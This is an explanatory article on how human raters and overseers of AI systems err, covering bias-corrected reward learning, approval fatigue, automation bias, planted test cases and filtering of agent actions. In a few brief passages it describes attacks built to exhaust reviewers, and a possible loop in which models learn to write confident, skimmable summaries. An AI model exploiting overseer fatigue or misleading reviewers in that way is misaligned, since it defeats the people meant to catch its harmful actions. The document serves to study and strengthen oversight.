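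| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

Suppose three raters in four prefer the faulty log-deleting script. With β fixed at 1, the learned reward gap is ln(1/3) = −1.10, so the faulty script scores higher. Fixing β at 0.5 instead doubles the gap to −2.20, because the formula depends on β multiplied by the gap. Now suppose the language model gives the three wrong choices a D of 0.6 and the correct one a D of 0.2. The best-fitting gap is then about +5.6, so the correct script scores higher. With this three-to-one split, the gap favours the correct script once a correct choice has more than three times the β of a wrong one.

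Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had written to provoke biases. In a classic example, the Linda problem, people read about a former student activist, and most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the answer that a bias would suggest. They then created artificial labels, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

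They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. The larger of their two datasets had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and these are the results on 2,900 questions held back for testing:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each choice | 67.6% |

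Other fixed values and random values of β did about as badly as β = 1. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the adjusted version reached 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for fixed β. It still reached 53.5% with five biased labels for every correct one. Scores on a general test of truthfulness barely changed.

### The detector supplies the missing knowledge

All of these choices were simulated, and every question had a known answer. The split between biased and correct labels was the same for every question, so the labels alone did not indicate which answer was right. That information came from the language model that estimated D. The study compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but a comparison with a model trained directly on the detector's preferences would be more revealing. If that model did equally well, the simulated human labels would have added nothing.

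The detector, another version of Mistral-7B, identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs after the researchers used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the biases it consistently got wrong and reversed its scores for those. Adjusting β improved results over fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the detector's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point for the four where it was below 55%, close to guessing. So the method can correct a bias only if the detector recognises it, and a detector that is itself biased towards tidy code will miss the faulty script too.

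The correction also depends on D describing the rater's choice and not just the question. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, Horter and colleagues got 54.6% correct answers when D depended on the choice and 9.4% when it depended on the question alone, compared with a baseline of 9.9%. Using the question alone doesn't help because if all four choices get the same β, the three wrong ones still outweigh the right one.

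An earlier paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024), also adjusts the preference formula for how reliable a rater's feedback is likely to be. According to Horter and colleagues, its method estimates reliability from signs in the situation, such as the time a rater spends or the predicted difficulty of the comparison. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the method produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

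This could work when a dataset contains both easy and hard comparisons, because the reward model can learn from the easy ones that accuracy matters and apply that to the hard ones. Horter and colleagues used only questions meant to provoke a bias, so their result is only weak evidence against it.

Carry-over error is harder to detect than the biases in these datasets, because the detector processes one comparison at a time, without a record of what the rater saw before. Even with that record, a developer who gave less weight to every approval that follows a similar approved case would discount the many correct approvals as much as the few wrong ones. The detector has to find approvals that conflict with a feature that distinguishes the two cases, such as a version identifier that doesn't match. If software can check that feature reliably, it can correct the label directly, so reweighting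 is most useful when the evidence suggests a choice was wrong but doesn't prove it.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Some methods estimate reliability from the ratings alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the true preferences from the annotators' labels and estimating how often each annotator's labels differ from those preferences. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight, w. (Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.) A label with w = 1 counts fully, a label with w = ½ has no effect, and a label with w = 0 counts as a vote for the other answer.

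The second method can find the true preferences only if most comparisons are reliable. The first is also vulnerable to errors that most annotators share. When most annotators get a look-alike case wrong, it will probably treat the careful minority as unreliable.

A β between 0 and 1 can reduce or remove a wrong label's influence, but it can't reverse the label. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses models in which a rater's trust value can also be negative, so that the rater's choices count as evidence for the opposite answer. This helps when one rater is consistently wrong and others are right. It doesn't help when everyone is wrong, because the model predicts exactly the same choices if the signs of all the trust values and rewards are reversed.

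The data may not show whether raters fall into different groups. If 70% of choices favour a script, everyone might pick it 70% of the time, or 70% of raters might always pick it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify such groups, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

### Work back from what the evaluator believed

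A belief model may let a developer correct a score even when every evaluator made the same mistake. In the earlier example, a robot hand either grasps a ball or stops in front of it. The evaluator cares about two features, "task done" and "only looks done", but this time the developer doesn't know their values and calls them a and b.

From the front, both runs look the same. The evaluator's believed features are (0.9, 0.1) and the score is 0.8, so

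0.9a + 0.1b = 0.8

Many values fit this equation. One solution is a = 1 and b = −1, and another is a = b = 0.8, which would mean that the evaluator likes a fake grasp as much as a real one. The developer then shows the evaluator a side view of a hand that has stopped short of the ball. The believed features are now (0.2, 0.8) and the score is −0.6:

0.2a + 0.8b = −0.6

Multiplying the first equation by 8 and subtracting the second gives 7a = 7, so a = 1 and b = −1. The developer can now correct the 0.8 that the evaluator gave the fake grasp after seeing it only from the front. Its true features are (0, 1), so by the evaluator's own values it should score −1. The developer can make this correction only if they know, for example from a sensor, that the hand never touched the ball.

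Lang and Forré use the term *ambiguity* for whatever the feedback leaves open about the value of runs. After the first equation, for example, the fake grasp might have been worth −1, 0.8 or many other values. A belief model is *complete* if no ambiguity remains. Completeness doesn't always require finding the value of every feature. If two features always occur together and in equal strength, only the sum of their values affects how good a run is.

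Their code-review example, in which a reviewer misses a security hole, shows what completeness requires. If the reviewer never notices any hole, the value of "vulnerability" never affects a score, so no amount of feedback will reveal it. But if the same reviewer marks down other code for an obvious hole, the developer can learn the value there and apply it to the code where the reviewer missed the hole. A rater's verdicts on cases they read carefully could likewise help correct verdicts they carried over from similar-looking cases.

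In practice, scores are noisy, so the second view has to be informative. Suppose the evaluator had seen a slightly different front view instead of the side view, with beliefs of (0.8, 0.2) and a score of 0.6. The solution would be the same, but raising that score by 0.1 would change b from −1 to −0.1. With the side view, the same error changes b only to −0.87.

### When the beliefs are not known exactly

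Nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement called *covering*. A belief model covers the correct one if, whatever the evaluator's values are, it can reproduce both the scores the evaluator would give and the true values of the runs. It may contain features the evaluator never thinks about separately. For example, the developer's model could split "only looks done" into "hand in front of the ball" and "hand behind the ball", and still represent this evaluator by giving both features a value of −1.

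If a model of the evaluator's beliefs covers the correct model and is also complete, the developer can recover the right values from it. Adding features makes it easier to cover the evaluator's beliefs but harder to keep the model complete, because the split feature creates a third unknown and two scores are no longer enough to recover the values.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a foundation model, meaning a large AI model trained on very broad data:

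1. Give the foundation model the full record of a run. Its internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way, stand in for the true features.
2. Adapt the model to represent the evaluator's beliefs. This could mean prompting it about what the evaluator would think, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. These activations stand in for the believed features.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the evaluator's scores from the activations in step 2.
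4. Apply the same formula to the activations in step 1 to score what really happened.

This is the calculation with the robot hand, but with thousands of features. Lang and Forré call it a "preliminary proposal" in the published abstract and have not tested it. For the last step to work, an activation must mean the same thing when the model represents the facts as when it represents the evaluator's beliefs. The adapted model must also make the evaluator's mistakes, and there is no particular reason to expect an earlier version of an AI model to make the same mistakes as a tired rater. To capture carry-over, the prompt would have to include the cases the rater had just judged.

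### Choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Guessing an evaluator's beliefs is difficult, but an algorithm that infers both the beliefs and the values from the scores can get both wrong. In the robot hand example, suppose the evaluator's beliefs were the reverse of what the developer assumed, (0.1, 0.9) for the front view and (0.8, 0.2) for the side view. The same two scores then give a = −1 and b = 1, so an evaluator who wants fake grasps and misreads every picture fits the data perfectly.

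Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all the person's errors. For any behaviour and any set of values, there is a planner that connects the two. A rater who approves a healthy deployment of the old version could fit any of these descriptions:

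| What the rater wants | How the rater decides |
|---|---|
| The new version running | Skims and trusts the healthy status |
| A healthy service, whatever the version | Checks everything and makes no mistakes |
| Nothing in particular | Approves out of habit |
| A broken service | Always picks the verdict that works against this goal |

Watching the rater for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who calls instead of folding in a poker game against Bob. She may want Bob's money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to charm Bob by losing and take his confident manner as a sign that he will win.

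Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest, so the simplest explanation isn't necessarily the right one. One such explanation describes what the person does and adds that they want exactly that, which makes it hardly longer than the description alone. A realistic explanation also has to specify each bias and its strength. Reversing both the values and the planner in an explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. These results depend on a reasonable measure of simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is more complex.

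They conclude that an algorithm needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's wants or shortcomings that observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example that a rater doesn't secretly want the service to fail.

### Assumptions that make a bias learnable

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well human biases can be learned under a few modest assumptions. They assumed that a person makes the same kinds of mistakes in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

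The "people" were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids with good and bad squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some overestimated or underestimated their chance of slipping, and some gave in to nearby rewards. Half also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how each agent planned and used this to infer the agent's goals. The researchers then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

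| Approach | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent makes no mistakes | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent makes only random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learn the mistakes from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn mistakes and rewards together, starting from a nearly rational agent | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Either additional assumption alone prevented the collapse, and learning the mistakes worked better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake.

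But for an agent that made no mistakes, the methods that used a neural network to imitate planning recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact mathematical model of planning recovered 98.1%. When the same agent acted with random noise, the exact model recovered only 8.7%. A precise theory of someone's errors therefore works very well if it is right, but can do worse than a rough one if it is wrong.

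Shah and colleagues left the availability heuristic out of their 2019 experiments because they judged it too dependent on context to have an obvious equivalent on a grid. They used overconfident and underconfident agents instead. The assumption that a person's mistakes are stable across tasks is also doubtful for carry-over, because the same rater may check one script carefully and skim the next, depending on what came before.

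Later theoretical work examines how accurate a model of human behaviour needs to be. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that no such model will be completely right. For the most common models, they derive exact conditions that determine which departures from the model are harmless and which lead to false conclusions about what a person wants. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model could cause large errors and a more accurate one reduced them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of ambiguity in inferred preferences to people who give extra weight to immediate rewards.

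Economists also work in reverse, using known goals to infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods economics and machine learning use to infer what people want from what they do. In one of its examples, tennis serves, players want to win, so researchers can treat the reward as known and infer the server's beliefs from the choice of serve.

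### Measure the error on cases with known answers

For AI raters, the equivalent of a known goal is a set of test cases with trusted answers, and using them doesn't require a neural network. Suppose the test cases show that raters approve 95% of sound deployments and 36% of those still running the old version. In ordinary work they approve 92% of deployments. If s is the share that are faulty, then

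0.95(1 − s) + 0.36s = 0.92

This gives an s of about 5%, although the raters rejected 8%. The result is sensitive to the approval rate for sound deployments. s would be 3.4% if that rate were 94%, and 6.7% if it were 96%, so the test needs many sound cases as well as look-alikes.

The same rates determine how strongly each verdict counts as evidence. An approval is 0.95/0.36 = 2.6 times as likely for a sound deployment as for a faulty one, and a rejection is 0.64/0.05 = 12.8 times as likely for a faulty one. If two raters approve a deployment and one rejects it, the odds that it is sound are multiplied by 2.6 × 2.6 / 12.8, or about 0.54. The three verdicts together are therefore evidence against the deployment, even though a majority vote would approve it. If 5% of deployments are faulty, this one has about a 9% chance of being faulty, which may justify asking an expert.

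This calculation assumes that raters err independently on a given case. If they make the same mistake, the second approval adds little evidence. The test cases must also resemble ordinary work, including what raters see beforehand. Raters who recognise a test will check more carefully, and the developer will then trust their everyday approvals too much. Measuring the 36% figure to within ten percentage points takes about 90 independent judgements, and the developer has to measure it separately for each kind of look-alike.

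### Who decides that a preference is a mistake

These methods all train a model on something other than what people chose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

That is a good defence for questions like the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer. It is weaker where experts disagree about what counts as an error, as they do about some classic experiments on base rates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

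Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by correcting raters' factual beliefs but not their values. A rater who approved the old version while believing it was the new one made a mistake, whatever their tastes. But a detector that treats a preference for longer answers as a bias would also discount the judgements of raters who want more detail.

A developer could check the detector by showing raters 100 choices it marked as biased, pointing out the discriminating feature in each, and asking whether they stand by their verdict. Some people will change an answer just because someone questioned it, so the developer should also ask about 100 unmarked choices, pointing out an irrelevant detail in each. If raters reverse 80 of the marked choices and 15 of the unmarked ones, the detector is mostly finding mistakes that raters recognise. If the two numbers are close, the detector is probably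 overriding real preferences, and the developer should restore the original weights.

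## Supervise a running system that is nearly always right

A developer can correct a rater's verdict before training on it, but an overseer's verdict takes effect at once. Overseers of a good system also see long runs of harmless actions, so when a new action reminds them of an earlier one, the earlier one nearly always deserved approval.

Suppose an overseer decides on 200 of a coding agent's actions a day, 250 days a year, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. The overseer then makes 50,000 decisions a year, and 50 of them, about one a week, involve a harmful action.

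| Share of harmful actions the overseer catches | Stopped | Missed | Share of all actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 99.91% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 99.95% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the overseer never stops a harmless action. The careful overseer and the one who misses half differ by only 20 rejections in 50,000, so it is hard to tell them apart from the approval log. Someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time.

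Three effects can lower the catch rate in this job:

| Effect | What brings it on | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-target misses | Harmful actions are a tiny share of the stream | Change the share and keep the session the same length |
| Habituation | The same kind of prompt keeps appearing | Keep the share the same and compare early prompts with late ones |
| Reliance on the machine | The system makes a recommendation and has usually been right | Show the same case with and without the recommendation |

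Each can occur without the others. People miss rare targets even when they search without AI. They can get used to a prompt even if half of the requests are dangerous, and they can follow bad advice in the first case they see. A coding agent that rarely goes wrong and constantly asks for permission causes all three.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that are the kind people are looking for. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial images of baggage for targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, and that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect.

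One harmful action in 1,000 is rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied millions of searches by people playing a game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An overseer with a 27% catch rate would miss 36 or 37 of the 50 harmful actions.

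Approval prompts differ from pictures of suitcases, so these figures can't predict how overseers will perform, but they are a reason for concern. The players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared, and each kind of harmful action is rarer than harmful actions overall. If the 50 harmful actions are of ten different kinds, each kind comes up on average five times a year, or once in 10,000 actions.

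When targets are rare, people usually report a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, takes this as a sign that they demand more evidence before saying "present" and stop searching sooner. Some misses may also be slips, where someone who has repeatedly pressed "absent" presses it again before they have finished looking. People can catch these slips if they can change their last answer, so delaying an approved command by a few seconds might let them correct some.

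A newer explanation is that people stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect.

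The researchers didn't control whose mind wandered or when, so tiredness could have caused both the wandering and the misses. If they are right, though, breaks should help more than instructions to look harder.

Other remedies have mostly failed. The effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, when they were filmed as they searched, and when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a later study. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and it also increased false alarms.

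### Approval fatigue

*Habituation* is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring. Among people who approve AI agents' actions, it is usually called *approval fatigue*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job itself causes it, because the same person has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge every request. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills an overseer needs, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure the effect itself.

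Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure for the same product was 93%. These rates don't prove that people aren't looking, since even a perfect overseer in the example above would approve 99.9%. It is more telling that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

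Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with habituation, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their normal work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be useful.

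*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a higher catch rate. In this randomised experiment, people who reviewed actions as they came up stopped about 60% of those that overstepped the agent's task, letting through 96 of 238. Each person saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. Rarity might therefore explain part of the gap, although the commands and the participants also differed. In the example with 50 harmful actions a year, reviewers would miss 20 at a catch rate of 60% and 43 at a rate of 13.6%.

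People also vary a lot in how closely they check. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned them off. Others read each request before deciding. A team's average catch rate can therefore look acceptable even if one member catches almost nothing.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers over a longer period. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents wrote for public projects.

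| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The latest tenth may contain more work by the busiest reviewers, so it is safer to compare earlier and later reviews by the same people. In that comparison, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The code changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

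Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who approved more also commented less. But a reviewer has less to comment on when the code is good, so better agents would produce the same pattern. All four main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They would have needed known faults in the code, spread over the seven months, to tell whether the reviewers had become less careful or the code had improved.

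Oversight can fail even when the overseer is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether the script installs a package or deletes a folder, so even an alert overseer can't tell from the prompt which it will do.

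Attackers could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a developer counts approvals as evidence of success, a tired overseer's clicks become training data, and the next model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They describe this as a potential loop and have no data showing that it has happened. A rater's systematic errors get into a reward model in the same way, but here the errors come from users who were not hired as raters.

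### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

Overseers often see a machine's recommendation alongside the case, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a machine gets worse.

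The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each one. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they chose its answers themselves. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

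| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the physicians with the AI's advice | 81% | 58% |
| Their confidence in their own answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Their trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18.

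Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. Answering first is a common recommendation for preventing over-reliance, and Mitchell and colleagues list it as a remedy. In the last block, however, the people who answered first scored 52% after seeing the advice, while those who saw the advice straight away scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, that isn't enough to conclude that answering first does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

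The first answers help explain why. Their accuracy stayed about the same through all four blocks, so the participants could still judge the sounds as well as before. From the second block onwards, they did worse after seeing the AI's advice than before, which means they gave up more right answers than wrong ones. Their confidence also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people blamed themselves for the disagreements because they had heard that the system was 96% accurate.

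The results also show how hard it is to say what a good overseer should do. In the first block, the physicians scored 81%, but accepting every answer from the AI would have scored 90%. In the later blocks, ignoring the AI would have been better. An overseer has to know how reliable the system currently is to choose between these strategies, and most participants didn't notice that its reliability had changed.

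Calling the participants "physicians" is slightly inaccurate, since 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI's decline was also unusually fast, and every participant went through the blocks in the same order. The trial is a good test of reliance on a machine, but it doesn't test how people detect rare targets, because half of the sounds were abnormal.

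*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience did make a difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
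| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much the good record mattered. A wrong suggestion might have misled people just as badly if no correct ones had come before it.

### Does it help to know that a machine made the judgement?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check a machine's work more strictly than a colleague's, in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

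| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average error left when a colleague suggested it | Average error left when an AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The suggested grade was always three points off, and teachers corrected about half of the error on average. When the grade was too harsh, they corrected less of the error if they thought the grade came from an AI. The gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label had no significant effect. Nothing in the results suggests that the label made teachers more cautious.

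Each teacher judged a single exercise, so neither rarity nor repetition could have affected the result. The difference between harsh and lenient grades suggests that people may correct one kind of mistake and not the other. If an automatic checker screens an agent's actions, a test of the human overseers should therefore include both dangerous actions that the checker wrongly cleared and safe ones that it wrongly blocked.

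*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a more encouraging result. In one of its experiments, 93% of the people who had received information about possible AI errors later said they had noticed some, as did 82% of those who hadn't. Both rates are far above the 12.5% in the heart-sound trial, but the task was easier because these participants only had to notice that the AI made mistakes, whereas the physicians had to notice that it was making more of them than before. People can also notice errors and still accept them, and participants who accepted more of the AI's biased advice tended to find it more helpful.

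### Planted test cases

One way to check an overseer is to plant harmful-looking requests and count how many the overseer stops. Having an expert re-examine some of the overseer's approvals would be simpler, but it would take much more work. With one harmful action in 1,000, the expert would have to go through at least 1,000 approvals to expect to find a single miss. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted requests *canaries* and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports already do something similar. Their software adds images of guns or explosives to the X-ray pictures of real bags, tells screeners at once when they have spotted a fake, and records their scores.

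The number of planted cases depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error e at the usual 95% confidence level,

n = 3.84 × c(1 − c) / e²

where c is the true catch rate.

| Margin of error | Cases needed if the catch rate is 50% | Cases needed if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 96 | 35 |
| ±5 percentage points | 384 | 138 |

Nobody knows the catch rate in advance, so it makes sense to plan for 50%. For our overseer, 96 cases is about two a week for a year. Even someone who catches all of 30 planted cases could still have a true catch rate of only about 90%, which would mean five misses a year.

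Fewer cases are enough to spot a serious decline. Suppose overseers take a break from the job after missing four or more of their last ten planted cases. This rule would pick out 83% of overseers whose catch rate has dropped to 50%, and only about 1% of those who still catch 90%. At two cases a week, however, ten cases take five weeks, so the rule can detect a lasting decline but not one afternoon of tiredness.

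Planted cases can be badly misleading if they don't look like real faults. For example, an overseer might catch 95% of blatant faults, such as a command to delete everything, but only 30% of faults that look like normal operations, such as a routine clean-up command that points at the live database.

| | Blatant | Look-alike | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| Real harmful actions | 20% | 80% | 43% |

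The test predicts nine misses a year, but the true number is more than 28. A test can easily end up with this mix because blatant faults are the easiest to invent. The remedy is to report the catch rates for blatant faults and look-alikes separately, and weight them by how often each kind occurs. This requires planting enough look-alikes to measure their catch rate. Past incidents are the obvious guide to the real mix, but they leave out faults nobody noticed. The list of confusable situations can supply some of the missing kinds.

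Planted cases also affect what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O that rarely appeared, with extra displays mixed in that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. The more often a letter appeared among the extra targets, the more students improved at finding it.

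In a version with an eye tracker, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the extra displays and 68.0% without them. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, rather than looking at more of the display. A final experiment suggested that the improvement came from the impression that targets were common, not from the feedback alone.

A year of planted deletion commands would probably make overseers better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting a leaked password. It would also make the catch rate for deletions look better than the rate for everything else. With 96 planted cases and 50 real ones, about two thirds of the harmful requests an overseer sees are planted, so the choice of planted cases largely determines what the overseer learns to expect. Planted cases are also not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*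 found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

The planted command must not be able to run, which Anthropic's study ensured by changing only the text on the screen. The command should appear at an unpredictable time and use real server and file names, or overseers will learn to recognise the test. The test should also include a few harmless requests that look odd, to show whether overseers have started to reject anything unusual.

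If the overseer approves a planted case, somebody should tell them soon afterwards. Otherwise they will remember it as one more request that turned out fine, and the test will worsen the problem it was meant to measure. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a score can stop being informative once people's jobs depend on it.

### Give the overseer fewer decisions

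Most of these problems shrink if the overseer sees fewer harmless requests. Suppose software approves the most routine 90% of actions and passes on the other 20 a day. The overseer then has ten times as long to review each one. If the software also approves five of the 50 harmful actions, the overseer never sees those five. But the other 45 are among only 5,000 requests, so the prevalence of harmful actions rises from 0.1% to 0.9%.

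An overseer who still catches half of the harmful actions they see will stop 22 or 23, fewer than the 25 they stopped before the filter. They have to catch more than 56% for the filter to improve safety. If the extra time and higher prevalence raise the catch rate to 80%, they will stop 36. A developer can find out which catch rate is closer to the real one by planting cases before and after introducing the filter.

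Human review may sometimes add little to an automated check. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw. The testers blocked six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, though, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

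Users should probably not write the filter on their own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, some participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. In the initial sample of 94 people, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up. A user can write a rule such as "always allow Python" in a moment of inattention, and it then applies to every later command.

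It may work better to have people approve plans instead of individual actions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, but 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste and not safety, but they show that people do push back when they have something to think about. An agent can depart from its plan, however, so the software would also have to stop any action outside the approved plan and send it to the overseer.

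## Decide what good behaviour in familiar cases proves about new ones

If an overseer reviews only a few of a system's actions, someone has to decide which actions can go ahead without a person's approval. People usually base this decision on a claim such as "reviewers found this system safe". Suppose reviewers found nothing harmful in 1,000 of a coding agent's deployments to ordinary websites, and a hospital now wants the agent to update its patient records system. Because the new job looks like the old ones, people may assume the agent is safe for it too. This is the same habit as approving a script because it resembles an earlier one, except that the judgement now covers a whole system.

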